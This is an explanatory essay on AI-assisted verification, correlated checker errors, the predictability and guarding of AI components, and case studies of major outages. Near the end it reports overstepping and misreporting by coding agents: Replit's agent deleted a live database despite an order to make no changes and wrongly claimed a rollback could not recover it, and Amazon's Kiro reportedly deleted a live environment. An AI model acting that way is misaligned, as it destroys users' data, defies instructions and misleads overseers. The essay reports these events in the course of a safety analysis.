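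Trying to prove software correct can reveal bugs that tests miss. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The work found hundreds of hidden errors, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина. One error appeared only when an image decoder received about 64 megabytes of data and had over two gigabytes of memory. A tool that tries many small random inputs could run for years without meeting those conditions.

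Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verification of a blockchain's software found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed when reviewing the code. The company also says that formal verification often leads to simpler software. This suggests that wider use of proofs could reduce complexity, though the evidence is the company's own experience, not a controlled comparison.

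### Checking a proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take about 197 days.

The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran it through several independent proof checkers, two of which come with proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. This let people confirm that the result was true without following the proof's 17 million lines.

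People did have to confirm that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier. Mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis means, and its statement takes only a few lines. Software specifications are seldom as short or as settled. The proofs about Signal needed thousands of lines of trusted description for one well-studied protocol. A bank would find it harder still to state everything its payment service must do for customers, regulators and other banks.

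A checked proof can reduce how much people have to review. If an agent changes a verified function and supplies a new proof that passes the checker, reviewers can skip the code and focus on whether the specification has changed. The amount they review then depends on the length of the specification, however much code and proof the agent writes.

### Whether two checkers make the same mistakes

Plans for AI review usually rely on several checkers. How much an extra checker adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the others. If each of two checkers misses a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *r*, the probability that both miss it is:

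*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

When *r* is 0, the misses are independent and the formula reduces to *p*². When *r* is 1, it reduces to *p*, because the checkers miss exactly the same faults and the second catches nothing the first missed.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
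| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second checker removes only about half of the faults the first one missed, however good both are. If the misses were independent, it would remove 90% of those faults in the middle column and 99% in the last, so the loss from correlation grows as the checkers improve.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions of a program written by separate teams fail independently. Some engineers had proposed running such versions together and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-launch program from one specification, without communicating, and ran the results on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance.

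In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

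Voting still made the programs about three times as reliable. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million cases, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed on an average of 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures at all. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed less than once, an improvement of several hundred times.

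Studies of language models as judges of text have found the same problem. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they provide about as much evidence as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1 ÷ *r*, or about 2.6 here.

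*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten other judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the wording of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors. This weakens the case for Monperrus's proposal to rely on agreement among different agents. Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

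None of these judges was looking for bugs in code, so their correlations are only a rough guide to code review. People share blind spots too, as the 1986 experiment showed. None of these studies compared the faults that an AI misses with those that a person misses in the same changes, which is the comparison that matters most for replacing human reviewers.

A fairly poor human reviewer may be worth keeping if their misses are independent of the AI's. Suppose the bank's reviewing agent misses 10% of faults. Adding a second, equally good agent whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's would let 5.5% of faults past both. Adding a person who misses 40% of faults, but independently of the agent, would let only 4% through. That advantage would shrink or disappear if the person read the agent's verdict first and trusted it, the problem Siddique describes in hazard analysis.

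Engineers can also use more varied checks. A test, a proof and a reviewer who knows the bank's customers are unlikely to miss exactly the same faults. But if all three rely on the same mistaken specification, a program that does the wrong thing can pass all of them.

### Guidance for safety-critical systems

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment, such as an emergency stop, working correctly when needed. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, gives guidance on AI used as part of a safety system. It does not cover AI used to check systems, but some of its principles apply to both. It says that tests alone are not enough for a complex computer system, and that competent people independent of the designers should carry out checks. It also describes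 redundant and diverse parts that vote, which protects a system only to the extent that the parts fail in different ways.

The IET found no agreement on good practice for checking AI in these systems. It recommends that engineers apply existing safety standards wherever they can. Where they can't, they should justify an equivalent approach. If that also fails, they should keep the AI away from functions that affect safety or put a separate safeguard around it.

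An engineer could first use an AI to look for extra faults in braking software. This is easy to justify, because the existing checks remain in place if the AI misses a fault. Letting the AI's approval replace one of those checks later would require evidence of how many faults it misses, and of how often the remaining checks miss the same ones.

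## What predictability means and what AI does to it

AI can make a system less predictable in one respect and leave it just as predictable in others. Whether the argument's conclusion holds therefore depends on who is making the prediction and what they are trying to predict.

### Four kinds of prediction

When people call a system predictable, they may mean any of these:

- **Repeatability:** the same input gives the same output every time.
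- **Failure rate:** someone can forecast how often the system will fail overall.
- **Failing cases:** someone can say in advance which cases the system will get wrong.
- **Effects of a change:** someone can say what altering one part will do to the whole system.

Suppose two brake controllers each fail once in 1,000 demands. Controller A fails at random. Controller B fails whenever the road is icy and never otherwise, and one demand in 1,000 comes on ice. Only B is repeatable, and only B's failures are foreseeable. Engineers who know about the ice can prevent every B failure by keeping its cars off icy roads. They can't prevent A's failures this way, but they can have A retry. If A's failures are independent, both attempts will fail only once in a million demands, whereas B will fail on ice however often it retries.

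A's failure rate is easier to forecast in a new place. Where one demand in ten comes on ice, A still fails once in 1,000 demands, but B fails once in ten. B's failures also come in bunches. If 10,000 cars each brake hard once a day and the whole region freezes on one day in 1,000, both controllers average ten failures a day. A fails in between 4 and 17 cars on most days, but B might work perfectly for nearly three years and then fail in all 10,000 cars on the same day, which could overwhelm the hospitals.

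The carmaker cannot predict from any of this what will happen if it changes the controller to brake harder. The cars will stop sooner, but drivers behind may run into them more often, and tests of the controller alone would not reveal this. This is another example of interactive complexity, which *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) treats as the defining feature of a complex system.

### Who makes the prediction

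Controller B is predictable to an engineer who knows about the ice. To a driver who doesn't, its failures look as random as A's.

This matters most when AI builds the system. If a coding agent rewrites the bank's payment service, the new code is as repeatable as any other, because no model runs inside it. But the bank's engineers may know less about what it does. A programmer who wrote the service might remember that it rejects payments dated 29 February. If an agent wrote it and nobody read it closely, the engineers may not find out until customers complain.

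They can still recover the knowledge by studying the code, if they have time. The earlier experiments found that agents sometimes alter how code handles errors without breaking any test, which would also make the effects of a change harder to foresee.

The studies of AI-written code described earlier measured the code and the reviews, not how well engineers could predict what the code would do. A direct experiment would give engineers some inputs and ask them to predict the outputs of code written by themselves, a colleague or an agent. Until someone does this, we can only guess how much predictability is lost.

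### Why one prompt can give different outputs

When AI is part of the system, even repeatability is in doubt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores to probabilities and usually uses them to draw the next token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a computer's random draws come from a formula with a starting number, called a seed. If the seed, model, input text and numerical conditions are all the same, the output will be too.

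Engineers can also remove the draw by setting a value called the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the token with the highest score. The output still varies, although the same prompt should then always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen3 model produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

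The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 disappears because it is too small relative to 10²⁰. A model computes its scores with huge numbers of additions, and a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens have almost the same score, these tiny differences can change which one scores higher, and every later token is then based on different text.

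Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with this change instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode built on this work for SGLang, a program that runs models. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that such programs have begun to adopt the fix. It is not yet universal, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the variation as a problem for tests that assume one prompt has one answer.

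A company can therefore make a model give the same answer to the same input if it accepts some loss of speed. This is less useful than it sounds, because a customer who adds a comma to a question has sent a different input, and repeatability doesn't help the company predict how the answer will change.

Agents have further sources of variation because they act on what they find. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer disputing a refund, one run of the agent asks a question, another checks the account first, and another passes the case to a person. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so a small difference can grow. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of going differently, two runs will diverge about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). Even with a fixed seed, runs can differ because a web page has changed or a database responds too late. To repeat a run exactly, engineers have to record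 everything the agent received and play it back.

### How consistent AI agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured agents' consistency separately from their accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it.

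If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

Two agents with the same 60% accuracy can get very different scores on this measure. An agent that always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 scores 1, while one that completes each task on three attempts out of five scores 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it always completes, but there are no such tasks for the second.

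Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Most agents coped well when a tool failed or data arrived in a new format, but rewording the instructions changed some models' results. A score combining consistency, robustness to such disturbances and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more.

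The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Rabanser and colleagues also used one agent program for each set of tasks, and developers have released stronger models since.

One objection is that capable models will become reliable anyway, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at the limit, where an agent never fails, and that current agents are far from it. But the objection has some force well before the limit. Controller A, which fails at random once in 1,000 demands, would score 0.996 on their measure, barely below B's 1. At that failure rate, the consequences of a failure matter more than the consistency score.

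### Scattered errors and systematic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models tend to make the same mistake repeatedly or a different one each time. They used a standard way of dividing up error:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The paper calls variance's share of the error "incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

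The researchers applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so they also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning were still more incoherent than those with shorter reasoning, though about as accurate.

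Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, the organisational version of the catastrophe argument becomes more plausible relative to Christiano's account, in which systems learn to secure good reports. But the researchers worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a model towards a badly chosen goal, which is how Christiano's account begins. The models they tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

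Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more predictable. For example, if total error falls from 40 to 10 and variance falls from 20 to 8, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. Some of the measured variance may reflect sensitivity to wording, because the science and general-knowledge prompts contained different worked examples each time.

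Scattered errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Controller A has the same advantage over B when each tries again. Averaging works for questions, but not for actions that an agent can't undo, such as sending a payment.

### Which cases will fail

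Users usually expect a model to fail on the tasks they find difficult. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They gave the models sums, anagrams, and questions on geography, science and text editing, and rated each question by how hard people expected it to be.

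The models failed more often on questions people expected to be hard. But apart from GPT-4 on easy science questions, there was almost no level of difficulty at which they were always right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, so its success on hard questions didn't guarantee that it could answer easy ones.

Those models are now obsolete, but researchers have found similar mismatches in newer ones. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some word puzzles, over 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while the models tested missed them more than 92% of the time.

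*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared models' accuracy on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam with the error rates of hundreds of thousands of candidates. The candidates' error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy from question to question when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they reasoned first. This mismatch between human and model errors matters less as models improve, because there are fewer failures to predict. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% of the questions right, missing about two.

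Vision is a starker case. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sets 85 problems that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as tracing a rope through a tangle or counting the patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, even though Fable 5 led most rankings for reasoning and coding. Coding agents that could write their own image-processing programs solved 24.7% to 50.6%.

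Anyone who judged Fable 5 by its code would not have expected this weakness. But now that it is known, it resembles controller B's trouble with ice, and a company can avoid giving these models that kind of work. People are bad at guessing which cases will fail, but testing can partly replace guessing.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates the demands of each question on 18 scales. A separate program then uses the ratings to predict whether a given model will answer correctly, and the paper reports that it predicts well even on new kinds of task. A program trained on a model's past results may therefore be able to predict failures that would surprise a user.

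### Whether models can estimate their own success

A model can also report its confidence in each answer, and a company can send the low-confidence cases to a person. This requires both calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the company choose which answers to check.

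Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The agents gave these ratings after finishing the task, so a low rating could be used to hold back a written answer but not to stop a refund the agent had already issued.

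Difficulty ratings made beforehand seem less useful. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. They could pick out the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their success. Adding a misleading detail hurt performance most on problems the model had rated easy. A company that checked only the problems its model rated as hard would miss many of these errors.

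### Forecasting how often a system will fail

An insurer can forecast the number of claims from a million drivers without knowing who will crash. Similarly, a company can forecast the failure rate of a large fleet even if it can't predict any single failure. If cars with controller A brake hard a million times a day, they will have about 1,000 failures, and the daily count will usually be within 6% of that. This percentage shrinks as the fleet grows.

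The forecast holds if failures are independent, conditions stay the same and somebody notices the failures. The first two assumptions fail for Controller B on a frosty morning. Software updates can also change the conditions, so a service record from before an update may not be reliable evidence of how the system will perform after it.

Failures are harder to forecast when they are so rare that nobody has seen one. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a rule of thumb. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. If they also have strong reasons to believe it contains no faults, they can expect about 10*n* more failure-free hours. Ten thousand hours of testing could then support a forecast for 100,000 hours in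 service, perhaps the first year of a small fleet, and that year's record would support a forecast for a larger one.

The strong reasons to trust a forecast come from understanding the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for trained models at present. A company can still forecast a model's common failures by counting them, but it has much less basis for forecasting the rare ones.

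### What a change does to the whole system

Researchers have measured this kind of predictability least, because most tests examine one model on a fixed set of tasks. In the exam study, Park and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, had comparable scores when they reasoned before answering. But reasoning helped Sonnet 4 most on the questions that people found easy and Sonnet 4.5 most on the ones they found hard. This suggests that, as with the two versions of the brain-scan program, similar overall scores can hide a change in which cases fail.

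The system around the model can also change without anyone at the company altering it. Rueß and Burton give the example of a self-driving car in heavy traffic with human drivers and other manufacturers' automated cars, each following its own rules. Together they form a temporary system that no manufacturer designed or controls. A new version of one company's software could affect how the others' cars behave, and that company could not discover this by testing only its own car.

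### Putting a guard around an unpredictable part

Engineers don't always need to predict what a part will do if they can limit what it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches to AI parts. In the trustworthiness approach, engineers try to make the model itself good enough to rely on, through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. In the dependability approach, they rely on the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of which they can verify by conventional methods. Real systems often combine the two.

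A guard is a component that monitors the AI part and overrides it when it is about to break a safety rule. One example is an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to leave the area.

Suppose the aircraft is a drone that can hover, and it flies towards the boundary at 20 metres per second. The guard needs half a second to react and can then slow the drone by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is:

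distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

This gives 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 50 metres. The engineers add 10 metres in case the position reading is slightly wrong. The guard therefore takes control 60 metres from the boundary and brings the drone to a hover, whatever the AI commands. We can then predict that the drone will be inside the area in ten minutes, even though we can't predict exactly where.

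That claim rests on a few assumptions that engineers can check. If a tailwind reduces the deceleration to 4 metres per second every second, the drone needs all 60 metres to stop, leaving no margin for an error in its position reading. The guard must also act while a safe action still exists. For emergency braking, Rueß and Burton require that braking from any state in a defined safe set must leave the car in that set.

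A guard also makes the effects of changes easier to predict. The drone's maker can retrain the AI every week, and the claim about the boundary will still hold if the guard, the sensors and the drone's ability to slow down stay the same. But the claim covers only the boundary, so the drone could still fly into a tree.

### Where no simple action is safe

The drone's guard works because position is easy to measure and hovering is safe. Many systems lack one or both of these advantages.

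A guard for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians, and detecting them usually requires AI. If the guard relies on the car's own AI for this, it will miss whatever that AI misses. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car first detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept switching its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted the person's path. A guard that relied on those classifications would have checked the car's actions against the wrong information.

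A separate guard can use simpler sensors and just brake when something is ahead. But a forward collision is only one kind of danger, and one US study sorted crashes into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

Stopping can also create a hazard. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a surgical robot that stops partway through an operation may endanger the patient.

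Crude guards also raise false alarms. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a car's AI recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency system detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. They suggest adding a middle layer, as nuclear plants do. One system runs the plant, another corrects it when it drifts towards a limit, and a third, which engineers have verified to a much higher standard, shuts it down. In the car, the middle layer could change lanes early to avoid the box. This layer might use AI, because it is there to make emergency braking rare, and the safety claim still depends on the simple emergency system.

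Guards are hardest to design for general-purpose models, because their mistakes are often plausible text. A hospital could prevent a tenfold overdose by blocking any AI-written prescription above a maximum dose. But this check would miss a normal dose of the wrong drug, and recognising that error would require much of the knowledge that the hospital wanted from the AI. For general-purpose models, Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure, though they note that this approach does not directly apply where a failure would be irreversible.

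## Outages and accidents as tests of the argument

If the argument is right, systems that fail badly should tend to be complex and tightly coupled, to have changed recently, and to depend on an unchecked assumption. This suggests six questions to ask about any failure: was the system complex and tightly coupled, had it just changed, what did people assume, which check was missing, could anyone have foreseen the failure, and did AI cause it?

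### Two failures before modern AI

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the Flash Crash. In a joint report that September, US regulators traced it to one firm's automated program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

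That rule made sense only if heavy trading meant there were plenty of willing buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Prices began to recover after the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

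The market was complex and very tightly coupled, and the pause worked because it added slack. The selling program's operator could have set a minimum price without foreseeing the exact sequence of events. The cause of the crash is still disputed. The exchange rejected the emphasis on the selling program, and US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

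Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, failed in a simpler way on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, Knight had installed new trading software on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending orders without recording that earlier ones had gone through. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

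No second technician had reviewed the installation. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made matters worse because those servers now ran the old function too.

An engineer could easily have foreseen that dead code might run if somebody reused its switch. Neither failure involved a trained model or an AI coding tool, so the same weaknesses in a later outage are not evidence that AI caused it.

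### AWS, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, its services in Northern Virginia were disrupted for about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the disruption to a fault that removed the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, from DNS, the internet's address book.

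A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of the addresses that DNS should list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS runs three so that the work can continue if one fails. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but was then unusually slow to apply it.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and Enactor B applied the latest.
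3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the time but was now out of date.
4. Enactor B's clean-up routine deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process finishes first. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair, so people had to step in.

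They restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but most of the disruption came later. The system that starts customers' new servers has to renew a "lease" on each physical machine every few minutes, and many leases had expired. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out, which created still more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service.

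AWS had also designed its customer-support site to bypass an internal account service if that service failed to respond. Instead, the service responded with invalid data, which the designers had not prepared for, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

This outage is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident, and the interaction that started it came from copies that AWS had added for resilience. AWS describes the defect as latent, and its account does not name a recent software change as the trigger or mention AI. The exact timing would have been hard to predict, but the system broke a simple rule, never to delete the plan in use. Engineers could have tested whether the system followed that rule or tried to prove that it did. Several of the planned repairs loosen the coupling, for instance by limiting how much capacity a failed health check can remove.

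### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a trained model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the features, or traits of a request, to use in scoring. On 18 November 2025, a faulty version of this file caused the company's worst outage since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the file had always returned the columns of one set of tables, but after the change it also returned those of a second set. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that loaded it had room for 200. The new version exceeded that limit, and the software crashed. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, though a list of 60 would have to more than triple to exceed 200.

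Customers saw errors from 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. Engineers still needed almost three hours to identify the file as the cause and replace it. They were updating the database gradually, and it produced a new file every five minutes. Each file was good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing, which looked like an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time.

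Gradual release is meant to contain a bad change, but it failed here because the engineers released only the permissions change gradually and sent the resulting file to every machine within minutes. Cloudflare had a good reason to send the file fast, since attackers change their methods quickly. It could still have checked the file's size first, and it now plans to treat files it generates itself as cautiously as files from customers.

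AI was part of this system but did not cause the failure, which happened before the model could make a decision. It did give the system another input that could go wrong. On an older version of Cloudflare's software, nothing crashed and no error appeared, but every request got a score of zero, which marks a likely bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore blocked people as well.

### Amazon's disputed outages

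Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

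Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, because the company's systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. If an engineer follows an AI tool's advice and changes a setting, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. AI here advises the person changing the system, rather than building the system or running as part of it. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, but might also have noticed how old the page was, which a confident summary can hide.

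The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents that set out a 90-day programme for about 335 critical retail systems, with "controlled friction" to slow down risky changes. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. It may have decided that its changes need more checking without believing that AI made them worse.

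In an earlier disputed case, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly acted by itself when it tried to fix a problem by deleting and recreating a live environment. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* reported that this disrupted one system serving parts of mainland China for 13 hours, and later added Amazon's denial. GeekWire quotes Amazon as blaming a misconfigured role, meaning that somebody had granted too much access, and Amazon said this could happen with any tool. A senior employee quoted by The Stack called two such outages "small but entirely foreseeable", though Amazon says the second never affected AWS.

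Both explanations of the December event could be correct, because the deletion required both the agent's excessive access and its decision to delete. To find out whether agents make such events more likely, Amazon would have to compare how often agents and people with the same access delete something they shouldn't. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The damage is less disputed in a case from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that a rollback could not recover the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the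 company would automatically separate live databases from those used in development.

Here the agent's action was the immediate cause. The system was not especially complex, and the failure was easy to foresee, since keeping test and live data apart is ordinary practice. Lemkin's instruction did not limit what the model could do. A database that rejected the agent's command would have been a guard in the sense used for the drone.

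### Microsoft, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* reports that the email service was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes and that some British hospitals cancelled operations.

ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* summarises an account published by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive. In July, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that pass traffic to its services. The update had a defect that could freeze servers under heavy load, especially newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores. The company released the update over several weeks and then ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

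The outage also depended on two other events. About 15 hours before it, Microsoft moved traffic from its messaging service Teams onto these gateways, a routine step. An unrelated problem the day before had also put nearly 14% of the gateway capacity out of service. Microsoft had enough spare capacity to cover that loss alone, but the combination triggered the defect at the busiest time of the American day.

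Traffic from frozen servers then moved to the others, so each failure made the next more likely. If a share *s* of identical servers is out and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its usual load. That is 16% more than usual with 14% out, double with half out, and five times as much with 80% out. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Barriers meant to confine the failure to one group of servers did not work.

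Moving traffic away from a broken server is normally a safety measure, but it makes things worse when overload broke the server. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* reports that Microsoft plans to shrink its failure zones and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure.

The three months of good service were evidence that the update worked under ordinary loads, but they couldn't replace testing the strongest machines at full load. Microsoft attributed the outage to a technical issue unrelated to AI, but its statement was too brief for outsiders to tell whether AI had helped write or review the July update.

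### US air traffic control, November 2026

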